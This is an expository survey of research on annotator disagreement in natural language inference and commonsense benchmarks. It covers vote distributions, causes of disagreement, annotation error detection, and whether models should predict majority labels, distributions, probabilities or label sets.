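|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0 to 0.141 | 100–0 to 98–2 |
| Second | 0.141 to 0.242 | 98–2 to 96–4 |
| Third | 0.242 to 0.436 | 96–4 to 91–9 |
| Fourth | 0.436 to 0.760 | 91–9 to 78–22 |
| Least agreement | 0.760 to 1 | 78–22 to 50–50 |

At least 91 of the 100 annotators chose the same hypothesis on about three-fifths of αNLI examples, and the few dissenting votes could be mistakes. On about one-fifth, at least 22 people chose the less popular hypothesis, far more than mistakes can easily explain. Nie and colleagues expected the full SNLI and MNLI datasets to show a similar U shape, because the pairs not selected would add a second peak near zero.

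### When both answers are plausible

Annotators can split on an αNLI item even when they understand the story the same way. Sadie could have wanted to reach the top and also almost given up on the way. An annotator who finds both hypotheses plausible still has to choose one, perhaps because of a very slight preference. All 100 people in the 58–42 vote could have been willing to accept either answer.

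The three NLI labels, by contrast, are mutually exclusive by definition, but *Threading the Needle* (2025) notes that annotators in some NLI datasets express uncertainty or endorse more than one label.

Multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning have the same problem as αNLI, often with more options. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, found that most of these benchmarks do not provide independent labels from several people, and that many papers are vague about whether more than one person labelled each question. The dataset that Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues (2023) describe in *TG-CSR* is an exception, as it includes the separate labels of all six annotators. To study the problem in most other benchmarks, researchers have to collect new judgements.

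Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, did this for 250 questions. Half came from Social IQa, which asks about social situations and offers three answers, and half from CommonsenseQA, which asks about general knowledge and offers five. The researchers collected two kinds of judgement:

- **Separate ratings.** Five people rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), without comparing it with the alternatives. Nobody rated more than one answer to the same question. This produced 5,000 ratings.
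- **A forced choice.** Five other judgements came from people who saw all the answers and picked the best one. If no answer won by at least two votes, the researchers collected five more.

One Social IQa question concerns Ash, who "redeemed themselves after retaking the test they failed", and asks how Ash will feel. The ratings were:

| Answer | Five ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
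| Accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| Proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

"Proud" has the highest mean, but it isn't the benchmark's correct answer. Most raters thought both "proud" and "relieved" were likely, and a person can easily feel both. The disagreement about the right answer arises largely because the question allows only one.

The wider results support this explanation. In both benchmarks, people agreed less on the best answer when the two most plausible answers had similar ratings. In each benchmark, 28 of the 125 questions had no clear winner after five votes and needed a second round.

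Palta and colleagues also found that the answer with the highest mean plausibility differed from the gold answer on 22.4% of questions in both benchmarks. However, when people saw the full set of options, their majority choice matched the gold answer more than 87% of the time, so the mismatch does not show that all of those gold answers are wrong.

The differences in plausibility were also often small. Averaged over all 125 Social IQa questions, the gold answer scored 3.86 and the highest-rated answer 3.98. This 0.12 gap comes entirely from the 22.4% of questions where the two answers differ, so the gold answer trailed by about half a point on average in those cases. Each answer had only five ratings, so one person changing a 2 to a 5 could close a gap that size. The 22.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the benchmark is mistaken, though it is a good indication of how often several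 answers are close competitors.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of tasks in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. They took 30 examples from each of nine benchmarks that had a single correct answer per question. They asked 117 people to rate every answer option from 0 to 100 and to rate their confidence separately. Each example received about ten responses.

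On average, individual responses matched the benchmark's answer 69.7% of the time. The rate was 88% for simple ethical questions, 68% for Social IQa, and 45% for a task on whether a remark is supportive, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. In that task, the benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as "unsupportive", but people gave it an average rating of 69.4, where 100 meant definitely supportive.

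The 68% for Social IQa is compatible with the higher figure from Palta and colleagues because Ying and colleagues counted individual responses, while Palta and colleagues counted majority choices. A majority can match the gold answer even if a third of individuals do not. The average of 69.7% is not a reliable estimate for commonsense questions in general, because Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks, including moral judgement, irony and dark humour, on which people are more likely to disagree.

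Many people also gave ratings in the middle of the scale and reported high confidence in them. A person can be sure that a remark is only somewhat supportive. If the task forces a choice between "supportive" and "unsupportive", people who share that view may choose different labels.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis et al., 2025) used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for questions with more than one correct option in HellaSwag, a test of picking the best of four endings for a short text. The model marked 8.0% of the 10,042 validation questions as having more than one. The rate was 11.7% for questions based on video descriptions and 6.2% for those taken from how-to articles.

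On a sample of its judgements, the model agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The 8.0% is still an estimate of how many questions could divide people, because nobody collected a distribution of human votes on them.

### How widely people share commonsense beliefs

Annotators fill the gaps in short texts with what they know about the world, and Dagan and colleagues' definition of textual entailment assumes that people share this knowledge. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, tested how far they do. They asked 2,046 people to judge 4,407 short claims that somebody had treated as common sense. Each person rated 50 randomly chosen claims, so each claim received about 23 ratings.

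For every claim, people answered whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers combined the answers into a score for each claim. If p is the share of people who agree, the consensus is

c = 2 × |p − 0.5|

Consensus, c, is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone agrees or everyone disagrees with the claim. Awareness, a, is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's answer. The claim's "commonsensicality" is the geometric mean of the two, √(c × a), so it is high only if both are high.

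*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) reuses the data and gives some examples. Everyone who rated "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic" thought that most others would agree with it, and 89% agreed themselves. The statement has a consensus of 0.78, an awareness of 1 and a score of about 0.88. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which gives a consensus of 0.14.

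The choice of claims affects the results here, as it did in ChaosNLI. Nearly a third of the claims were aphorisms or came from political campaign emails, where disagreement is unsurprising. A little under a third came from ConceptNet and ATOMIC, collections of everyday knowledge that researchers also used to build CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. Whiting and Watts found the highest scores for plainly worded, factual claims about everyday physical reality. People who read a caption about dogs on a pavement may therefore share more of the relevant knowledge than the average over all claims suggests.

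The scores of individual claims are also somewhat noisy. When Nguyen and colleagues split the raters into two random halves and scored every claim in each half, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60. Each half had about 12 ratings per claim, so some of the mismatch comes from small samples. The correlation would probably be higher with 100 ratings per claim, the number in ChaosNLI.

Whiting and Watts also measured how many beliefs a group has in common. Their "pq common sense" is the largest share of people, p, who give identical answers on a given share of claims, q. Nobody could rate all 4,407 claims, so they trained a model to predict the missing answers, according to CSSLab, their research group at the University of Pennsylvania. They concluded that collective common sense is rare. For a selection of 50 claims, about 8% of people shared a quarter of them and almost nobody shared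 half, according to *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides about the study by Liu (2024).

This measure is much stricter than agreement on a single claim, because everyone in the group must match on every claim counted. If 90% of people gave the most common answer to each claim, and their answers to different claims were independent, only about 28% would give the most common answer to all 12 claims (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). The figure can therefore be low for a long list of claims even when people agree strongly on most of them. Agreement on individual claims is more relevant to an NLI dataset, where each example depends on only a few pieces of background knowledge.

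## Why do people disagree, and how much of the disagreement is error?

Vote counts show how often people disagree, but not why. One way to look for causes is to study the sentences. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe examined 450 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and 60 more MNLI pairs where no label won a majority of the original five votes. They identified ten possible causes of disagreement and divided them into three groups: uncertainty in the meaning of the sentences, gaps in the guidelines, and the annotators' own behaviour.

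### Ten possible causes

In one premise, a speaker describes a venue, probably a stadium, as "not large enough" although about forty thousand people squeezed into it. The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people". Three of the original annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction. The disagreement comes from the meaning of "many". The speaker finds the place too small, but forty thousand people is a large crowd, and nothing in the text settles how many people count as "many".

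Other disagreements come from gaps in the guidelines. One premise is about something that Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, built for her father, "who served as Mughal Prime Minister". The hypothesis is that Jahangir served as Mughal Prime Minister. If both sentences refer to the same prime minister, the hypothesis is false. But both men could have held the post at different times, which would make the pair neutral. The guidelines did not specify which to assume. In ChaosNLI, 45 people chose neutral, 31 contradiction and 24 entailment.

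Annotators also have habits that lead them away from a strict reading. In one example, the premise is that 58% of a hospital company's beds are empty, and the hypothesis is the same claim with "said the report" added. There is no report in the premise, so the strict answer is neutral, but 97 of 100 people chose entailment. They apparently ignored the addition or did not think it mattered.

The table lists all ten causes for the 450 pairs with 100 votes each. Some pairs have more than one cause.

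| Group | Possible cause | Pairs | Mean votes for the top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | Vague, ambiguous or loosely related words | 124 | 66 |
| Sentence meaning | Implicature | 24 | 64 |
| Sentence meaning | Something the premise takes for granted | 12 | 58 |
| Sentence meaning | An inference that is likely but not certain | 165 | 65 |
| Sentence meaning | Typing errors and sentence fragments | 22 | 67 |
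| Guidelines | Whether both sentences refer to the same people or events | 75 | 66 |
| Guidelines | Which time the hypothesis refers to | 12 | 62 |
| Guidelines | A hypothesis that is a question | 15 | 63 |
| Annotator behaviour | Ignoring a small addition | 51 | 68 |
| Annotator behaviour | Choosing entailment because the wording overlaps | 8 | 65 |

Likely inferences and word meanings are by far the most common causes of disagreement. The averages in the last column are all fairly close together, so how much people disagree depends little on the type of cause. It depends more on the details of each pair. For example, 97 people ignored "said the report", but only 32 ignored "American" in a hypothesis about "current American history", and only 7 ignored "all year round" in one about hiring windsurfing equipment.

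Two annotators with graduate training in linguistics applied the categories to 110 of the pairs and agreed reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 (like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). But their agreement does not show that they correctly identified why the original annotators disagreed, because they worked from the sentences alone and had no record of what those annotators were thinking.

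### Asking annotators for their reasons

*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) collected annotators' reasons for their labels in a dataset called LiveNLI. At least ten people labelled each of 122 MNLI pairs and explained their choices in writing. They could choose more than one label if they felt uncertain. Jiang and de Marneffe had already analysed 110 of the pairs, and all five original annotators had agreed on the other 12.

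*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 83% of responses contained only one label, although people could choose more than one. We would expect people torn between two labels to choose both, so most of the variation comes from differences between people who each settled on one answer, rather than from individual indecision. This fits the separate peaks that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in slider ratings.

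The 83% single-label rate probably overstates how certain people were. Entailment and contradiction made up 53% of responses, which suggests that about 30% were neutral alone. The neutral option was that the statement "can be either true or false", which is a natural choice for someone who is unsure. People also had to explain every label they chose, so a second label meant more work for the same pay.

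The researchers had planned to use the 12 unanimous pairs to catch careless workers. The most popular label matched the original on all 12, but some people chose other labels and gave sensible reasons. One premise states that the original wax models of some river gods are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is "Thousands of people come to see the wax models". All five original annotators had chosen neutral, but in LiveNLI neutral received 73%, entailment 23% and contradiction 4%. One person chose entailment because museums generally attract many visitors.

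This seems to conflict with the pilot study by Nie and colleagues, who found little disagreement on 100 pairs with unanimous original votes, but their pairs came from SNLI, whose photo captions leave less to interpret. Their annotators also had to decide whether a hypothesis was "definitely correct", while people in the LiveNLI study decided whether it was "most likely to be true", an easier standard. Twelve pairs are too few to estimate how often people disagree about pairs whose original votes were unanimous.

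The explanations also revealed a cause that the linguists had not listed separately. In one pair, the premise is that most pundits side with the journalist George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of this view. Some people considered whether his following was very large, while others accepted that it was and considered whether his view on air strikes was the reason. They gave different labels partly because they were answering different questions. Linguists call the question that a sentence addresses the "question under discussion", and people differed over it in 28 of the 122 pairs.

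For individual pairs, the reasons people gave often differed from the causes the linguists had proposed. One of the researchers sorted the explanations into a revised version of the linguists' categories, and agreement with the earlier analysis was low (alpha 0.30). Some of the mismatch arose because a single new category replaced the two old ones for annotator behaviour. Even so, the taxonomy is more reliable as a list of what can divide readers than as an explanation of why they disagreed on a given pair.

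### Sentences with more than one meaning

People disagree on some pairs because a sentence has two meanings. Jiang and de Marneffe mention the premise "Then he sobered" and the hypothesis "He was drunk". The hypothesis follows if he was sobering up from alcohol, but not if he had taken another drug.

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 examples. Linguists annotated the examples, identifying each ambiguity by how it changes the relation between one sentence and another. This ties each label to a particular reading, whereas a vote count records only how many people chose the label.

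Liu and colleagues also tested whether language models could separate the possible meanings. Crowdworkers judged GPT-4's versions to be correct 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the versions in the dataset. GPT-4 was a leading model in 2023, so current models may do much better.

*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) renames the taxonomy's first group "ambiguity in sentence meaning" and argues that NLI models should represent the different interpretations directly. That works for the sobering example but not for every pair in the group. In another pair, somebody says "It's absurd but I can't help it", and "Sir James nodded again". The hypothesis is that Sir James thinks it's absurd. In ChaosNLI, 63 people chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. They could all have understood the sentences the same way and disagreed only about how strongly a nod suggests agreement. Likely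 inferences like this one were the most common cause of disagreement in the taxonomy, so a list of possible readings would leave much of it unexplained.

### Mistakes that annotators recognise themselves

A written reason can also reveal a mistake. One LiveNLI premise mentions a "brilliantly innocuous metaphor" devised by a manipulator, and the hypothesis is "The simile was created by the manipulator". One person chose entailment because "all metaphors are a subset of similes". Another chose contradiction because a simile is a different figure of speech. Most dictionaries would support the second person, but it is less clear whether the first made an error or uses the words more loosely.

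*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) defines annotation errors as labels given for invalid reasons, such as carelessness or a misunderstanding of the instructions. It distinguishes them from human label variation, which reflects real ambiguity or subjectivity. The distinction is sensible, but applying it requires someone to decide which reasons are valid.

Only six responses in LiveNLI, on three pairs, had explanations showing that the person had misread the text. That is a minimum, since people can misread a sentence and still write a plausible explanation.

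Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, let the annotators judge their own reasons. They built their dataset, VariErr, in two rounds:

1. **Labels and reasons.** Four annotators labelled 500 pairs chosen at random from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. They could give several labels to a pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. This produced 1,933 labels with reasons.
2. **Judging the reasons.** At least a month later, the same four people saw every label and reason for each pair, including their own, without names. They decided whether each reason made sense for its label, which produced 7,732 judgements.

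A label counts as an error on a pair if none of the people who gave it approved their own reason in the second round, and as valid otherwise.

Some of the errors were obvious slips. In one example, the premise is that the Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert local people, and the hypothesis is that their presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment, explaining that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand", which neither sentence mentions. In the second round, all four annotators rejected this reason, including the one who wrote it.

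In a less clear case, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text gives the price as 5 or 6 cents, but later rejected this reason, perhaps after reading a colleague's point that the text gives only the lowest price. Although two of the other three annotators thought the reason made sense, the label counts as an error because the annotator who chose it had rejected the reason.

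### How many labels were errors?

The four annotators gave 878 different labels to the 500 pairs, if we count each label once per pair. In the second round, 749 of these survived and 129 were errors, a rate of 14.7%. The rate varied greatly by label:

| Label | Before the second round | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 263 | 53 | 20% |
| Neutral | 403 | 23 | 6% |
| Contradiction | 212 | 53 | 25% |

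A neutral label is probably easier to defend, because the annotator only has to point out that the premise leaves something open. Entailment and contradiction need a stronger argument, which the annotator may find less convincing a month later.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also state that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs. That figure probably counts every pair with at least one rejected reason, since 129 erroneous labels could affect at most 129 pairs.

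Removing the errors cut the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50, which still leaves plenty of disagreement. Full agreement would give an average of 1, so the errors account for about a third of the excess. A stricter test keeps a label only if at least two of the other three annotators approved a reason for it. Under that test the average falls to 1.28, which removes nearly two-thirds of the excess. The share of disagreement that counts as error depends heavily on who judges the reasons.

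Neither test is clearly right. People who reject their own reasons may have noticed a mistake, or their colleagues may have persuaded them. The first test also misses mistakes, because people can make the same one twice. The second test catches more mistakes, but it also removes reasonable minority views.

### Can a program find the errors?

Four annotators spent about 40 hours each on these 500 pairs, so the method would take a lot of work on a large dataset. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested ways to find the same errors with less work. Each of these ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious.

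The main score was average precision. To calculate it, one goes down the ranked list and, at each error, records the share of labels so far that are errors, then averages those shares. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about 14.7%, the overall error rate.

| Ranking method | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
| Datamaps | 22.8% | 24 |
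| GPT-4's ratings of the written reasons | 31.3% | 46 |
| Fewest votes in ChaosNLI | 32.5% | 35 |
| Fewest votes in VariErr's first round | 40.8% | 42 |
| Fewest approvals from the other three annotators | 46.5% | 47 |

Datamaps trains a classifier on all the labels, records the probability the classifier assigns to each one during training, and ranks labels with low probabilities as suspicious. The method did poorly on its own, but it worked well for breaking ties between labels with the same number of votes in VariErr's first round. That combination had the highest average precision of all, 50.4%.

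The 100 labels that GPT-4 ranked as most likely to be wrong included nearly as many errors as the 100 picked using the other annotators' approvals. GPT-4 had an advantage over Datamaps because it could read the annotators' reasons for their labels, which most datasets don't include. Newer models may well do better.

Cleaning a dataset by deleting rare labels can remove more valid labels than errors. Of the 100 labels with the fewest ChaosNLI votes, only 35 were errors, and at least one annotator still stood by each of the other 65.

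### Erroneous votes in ChaosNLI

VariErr's 14.7% error rate counts each label once per pair, however many people chose it, so it is not the share of ChaosNLI votes that are mistakes. In a hypothetical example, 60 people choose entailment, 35 choose neutral and 5 choose contradiction, and only the contradiction votes are mistakes. The error rate is then one in three by label but 5% by vote.

Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021), in *Distributed NLI*, examined 100 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, each with 100 votes, for labels that would be wrong in almost any situation. Only four pairs had more than 10 erroneous votes, and none had more than 16.

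In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the premise is "you want to punch the button and go" and the hypothesis is that you don't want to push the button lightly but should punch it hard. The votes were 48 for entailment, 45 for neutral and 7 for contradiction. Zhou and colleagues counted the 7 contradiction votes as errors because nothing in the premise suggests pushing the button lightly. Without those votes, people would still be almost evenly split between entailment and neutral.

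In another example, the premise mentions a "tomb guardian" who gives visitors a candle to explore a catacomb, while the hypothesis mentions a "tomb garden" that gives thorough tours. Ten people chose entailment, perhaps because they misread "garden" as "guardian". They may also have assumed that "garden" was a typo, which would make their choice a little more reasonable.

These figures agree fairly well with the hidden checks in ChaosNLI, where practised annotators mislabelled about 8% of easy pairs. Both support the conclusion that mistakes alone can explain very small minorities but not large ones. In VariErr, annotators did not approve about 11% of their own reasons, but weak reasons are a broader category than labels that are wrong in almost any situation.

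The three researchers who did the hand check had built ChaosNLI themselves and also decided what counted as an error, so a stricter judge might have found more errors. To test whether the errors affected their own results, they removed the wrong labels that had more than five votes. This changed the scores of the models they were comparing only slightly and did not change the models' ranking.

### Same label, different reasons

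People can also agree on a label for different reasons. In one LiveNLI pair, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer". One person chose contradiction because the speaker is complaining about winter, not summer. Another chose it because they thought someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. Jiang and colleagues found clear differences of this kind in 16 of the 122 pairs, or 13%.

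*LiTEx* (2025) sorts the reasons people give for their labels into eight types. Six rely on the text, for instance on a similarity in word meaning, a logical conflict, or the premise not mentioning something. The other two rely on knowledge of the world. For example, given a pair about a sweatshirt and a tank top, one person said that people don't usually wear the two together, and another said that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

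A trained annotator applied the scheme to 1,002 SNLI pairs from e-SNLI, a dataset of written explanations for SNLI's labels. Each pair had three explanations. For 61.2% of the pairs, the explanations included more than one type of reason, although they all supported the same label.

The LiTEx figure of 61.2% is much higher than LiveNLI's 13%, partly because the LiTEx analysis counted any difference in explanation type, while Jiang and colleagues counted only very different explanations. The people who wrote the e-SNLI explanations had also been given the label to explain, so the 61.2% shows that a label often has several possible justifications, not that people reached it independently in different ways.

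Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the scheme to four annotators each from LiveNLI and VariErr, where people explained labels they had chosen themselves. Two people who gave the same type of reason usually chose the same label, but people who chose the same label agreed less often on the type of reason. On LiveNLI items where all four annotators chose the same label, only 62% of the possible pairings of their explanations matched in type.

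Part of this pattern probably comes from the categories. "The premise doesn't mention it" is nearly a definition of neutral, so two people who give that reason will almost always choose the same label. One exception is a LiveNLI item whose hypothesis is that an author's hunches about managing agencies were unrealistic. One annotator chose neutral because the text gives no information about whether they were realistic. Another chose contradiction because "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic". Both noticed that the premise lacked this information, but they disagreed about which label to use when information is missing. Clearer guidelines could probably prevent that kind of disagreement.

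Individual annotators also differed consistently from one another. In LiveNLI, one annotator relied on knowledge about how the world usually works in 54% of explanations, and another in only 16%. In VariErr, one annotator chose neutral nearly 60% of the time and another 44%, although they labelled the same 500 pairs. A label distribution therefore depends partly on who the annotators are, especially when there are only four or five. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses VariErr's repeated judgements as a case study in separating these stable differences between annotators from the difficulty of each pair.

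### Do logical words make people disagree?

Words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only" affect which conclusions follow from a sentence. If these words are hard to reason about, people should disagree more on sentences that contain them. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) tested this on all 3,113 SNLI and MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI.

The study concerns monotonicity, which describes whether a sentence stays true when a word is replaced with a more general or more specific one. "Some dogs bark" implies "Some animals bark", so "dogs" is in an upward position. "No dogs bark" implies "No puppies bark" but not "No animals bark", so "dogs" is in a downward position. In "Most dogs bark", neither replacement generally preserves truth.

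Choi wrote a program that used a fixed list of words to classify hypotheses as upward, downward, non-monotone (neither upward nor downward) or mixed. It labelled 2,558 of the 3,113 hypotheses upward, including every hypothesis that contained no word on the list.

Downward hypotheses had somewhat higher entropy than upward ones. In a random pair of one upward and one downward hypothesis, the downward one had higher entropy about 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. Within MNLI alone, this fell to about 56%. Some of the overall difference arises because SNLI has few downward hypotheses and less disagreement in general.

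The classes predicted little of the disagreement on individual pairs, accounting for only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variance in entropy. A model with 20 features, including counts of negations and several kinds of quantifier in both sentences, accounted for 5.0% on pairs it had not been trained on. People can disagree widely without any of these words. For example, one premise states that tourist offices can be very helpful, and its hypothesis states that some of them are very unhelpful. The votes were 25 for entailment, 49 for neutral and 26 for contradiction, although the program found none of its listed words in the hypothesis.

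Choi also checked whether these words lead to a different kind of disagreement, using 498 pairs from VariErr with their LiTEx categories. At least one explanation cited a logical conflict on 23% of the pairs with non-upward hypotheses and 21% of the others. Neither this difference nor the difference in annotation error rates was significant.

The program made some mistakes, such as treating "little" in "little children" as a word for a small quantity. Choi checked 300 hypotheses by hand and estimated that about 11% of those outside the upward class belonged in it. If the mistakes fell on the pairs where they would distort the result most, the true difference in entropy between the upward class and the rest could be negligible. Choi did not test the 3% to 5% figures this way. Random mistakes would normally make such figures too low, so a better program might find a somewhat stronger connection.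 It might also detect features that this one ignores, such as the "un-" in "unhelpful" and sentences with "if".

Another limitation is that ChaosNLI selected closely contested pairs from SNLI and MNLI, so its range of entropies is narrower than in the full datasets, where the same words could account for a larger or smaller share of the variation.

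## What should a model predict: the majority label, the distribution or something else?

Annotation errors explain only part of the disagreement in NLI data, so researchers have to decide what a model should predict when careful people choose different labels. Zhou, Nie and Bansal argue that it should predict the whole distribution of human labels. Others have proposed a single probability, a set of acceptable labels, an extra label for disputed pairs, or a separate prediction for each annotator.

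### The definition of distributed NLI

Zhou and colleagues define distributed NLI as the task of predicting a label distribution similar to the one a large population would produce. The model is a function f that takes a premise x and a hypothesis h and returns three probabilities:

f(x, h) = (q₁, q₂, q₃), where q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 1

These are the predicted shares of people who would choose entailment, neutral and contradiction. If pᵢ is the human label distribution for test pair i, the goal is to make the average divergence over all N test pairs as small as possible:

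(1/N) × Σᵢ D(pᵢ, f(xᵢ, hᵢ))

D is a measure of divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and positive when they differ. For αNLI, the model returns two probabilities, one for each hypothesis.

Nobody can question a whole population, so researchers estimate its judgements from the votes of 100 annotators, which adds some noise. If exactly half the population would choose entailment, about 96% of random samples of 100 people will contain between 40 and 60 who choose it.

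Zhou and colleagues kept the three labels instead of using a slider because most existing data has labels and people are used to answering "true" or "false" in daily life. The same definition would work for a distribution of slider ratings.

They divided the data into four parts:

| Part | Labels | SNLI | MNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One per example | 942,854 (both datasets together) | Same examples | 169,654 |
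| Development | One per example | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,059 |
| Soft-label development | 100 votes per example | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Soft-label test | 100 votes per example | 1,414 | 1,499 | 1,432 |

Researchers train the model on the training set and choose the version with the highest ordinary accuracy on the development set. They can then adjust its probabilities using the 100 examples with soft labels before measuring the divergence on the test set.

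The soft-label development set is deliberately small because developers will rarely have many such labels. Collecting 100 votes per example takes 10,000 judgements for a hundred examples and would take about 94 million for the NLI training data. Under the definition, developers who have a large set of soft labels can also train on it.

All the soft labels come from ChaosNLI, so for SNLI and MNLI the average divergence measures how well a model does on closely contested pairs. Its performance on a typical pair could be quite different.

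### The majority label

The majority label is the simplest target, and it works well when nearly everyone agrees. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gives the example of asking whether an image contains a bird.

Some applications also need a single answer. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* mentions automatic fact-checking, where someone has to decide whether to remove a statement as disinformation. If a system can give only one label, the majority label is most likely to match a randomly chosen reader's answer.

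The majority label hides how close the vote was. Plank objects that combining the votes keeps only one view, even when several are plausible. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the different views cannot all be right.

The distribution determines the majority label, but not vice versa. The case for predicting only the majority label therefore depends on practical advantages, such as cheaper data and simpler scoring.

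### One graded probability

A model could also predict how likely the hypothesis is, as a single number between 0 and 1. Chen, Jiang and colleagues call this task UNLI in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019). They collected new ratings for 61,597 SNLI pairs, about 12% of the corpus.

Workers used a slider to estimate the probability that the hypothesis was true given the premise. The slider had 10,000 steps and gave extra room to values near 0% and 100%, because people notice the difference between 0% and 1% more than the difference between 50% and 51%. Two or three people rated each pair, and the average of their ratings was the target.

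The ratings reveal large differences between pairs with the same label. For the premise "A man is singing into a microphone", SNLI labels all of these hypotheses neutral:

| Hypothesis | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage | 84% |
| A man performing in a bar | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium | 0.6% |

These differences also helped in training. Chen and colleagues trained a model on roughly 500,000 SNLI pairs, replacing each label with the average rating for that label. Its predictions correlated at 0.50 with the human ratings on the test set. A model trained on only about 55,000 individually rated pairs reached 0.63, and using both kinds of data raised the correlation to 0.66.

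On the development set, the combined model reached 0.68, while the average of three new human judgements reached 0.70. The model still made some odd mistakes. It gave a 72% probability that a race car sitting in the pits was going fast, although people put it at almost zero.

*Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025) continues the graded approach. It includes instructions for a language model to write new premises that make a hypothesis anywhere from 5% to 95% likely.

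A graded probability distinguishes likely inferences from unlikely ones, but like any average of slider ratings, it can hide a split between two groups of raters. Chen and colleagues were aware of this and said they were concerned with the uncertainty of inference, not the full range of human judgements.

In practice the two targets are related. Zhou and colleagues took a model adjusted with soft labels and compared its entailment probabilities with the UNLI ratings. The correlation was 0.66, close to the 0.68 of a model trained on UNLI. The adjusted model therefore tends to predict more votes for entailment on pairs that people rate as more probable.

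### Label sets and a label for disputed pairs

A third approach keeps separate categories but adds one for pairs that people disagree on. Zhang and de Marneffe tested this in *Identifying inherent disagreement in natural language inference* (2021), using the CommitmentBank, a collection of 1,200 short passages from news, fiction and conversation. At least eight people had rated each passage for how certain its speaker or author was that a particular clause was true, from −3 (certainly false) to 3 (certainly true).

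In one passage, Meg thinks about what would have happened "if she'd said Carolyn had borrowed a book from Clare". The hypothesis is that Carolyn had borrowed a book from Clare. The eight ratings were 3, 3, 3, 2, 0, −3, −3 and −3. Their average of 0.25 would normally count as neutral, although only one person gave a neutral rating.

*Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding* (2021), a thesis with a chapter on the study, gives the rules for the new label. A passage kept an ordinary label if at least 80% of its ratings fell in the range for that label, or if the ratings were close together and their average clearly favoured it. The other 585 passages, nearly half the collection, received the label "Disagreement".

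The researchers then sorted each passage's ratings from high to low and divided them into three groups. They trained one neural network on each group, so that the three networks imitated annotators who leaned towards entailment, neutral and contradiction. A final layer combined the networks' outputs to choose one of the four labels.

This method had an F1 score of 66.5 on the "Disagreement" label, compared with 61.9 for a standard network. F1 combines the share of disputed passages a model finds with the share of its "Disagreement" answers that are right, and 100 is perfect. The label was so common that always answering "Disagreement" would have scored 62.5, so the method had only a modest advantage.

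An extra label also leaves out which answers people were divided between. Jiang and de Marneffe therefore tried predicting a set of labels as well. In their ChaosNLI data, a pair counted as disputed if the top label had fewer than 60 of the 100 votes, and its set contained every label with at least 20 votes. The 604 disputed pairs had these sets:

| Labels in the set | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Entailment and neutral | 291 |
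| Neutral and contradiction | 205 |
| Entailment and contradiction | 32 |
| All three | 76 |

Label sets containing only entailment and contradiction were rare. A single "disputed" label would hide this. Jiang and de Marneffe found that the model that predicted sets recovered the possible interpretations better than the one with an extra label.

Label sets are easy to read and give a program something definite to act on, but they require a cut-off. With a cut-off of 20 votes, a label with 19 is left out, while a label with 20 counts the same as one with 55. To avoid unclear cases, Jiang and de Marneffe left out the ChaosNLI pairs whose top label had between 60 and 80 votes, so their results do not show how well the method handles those pairs.

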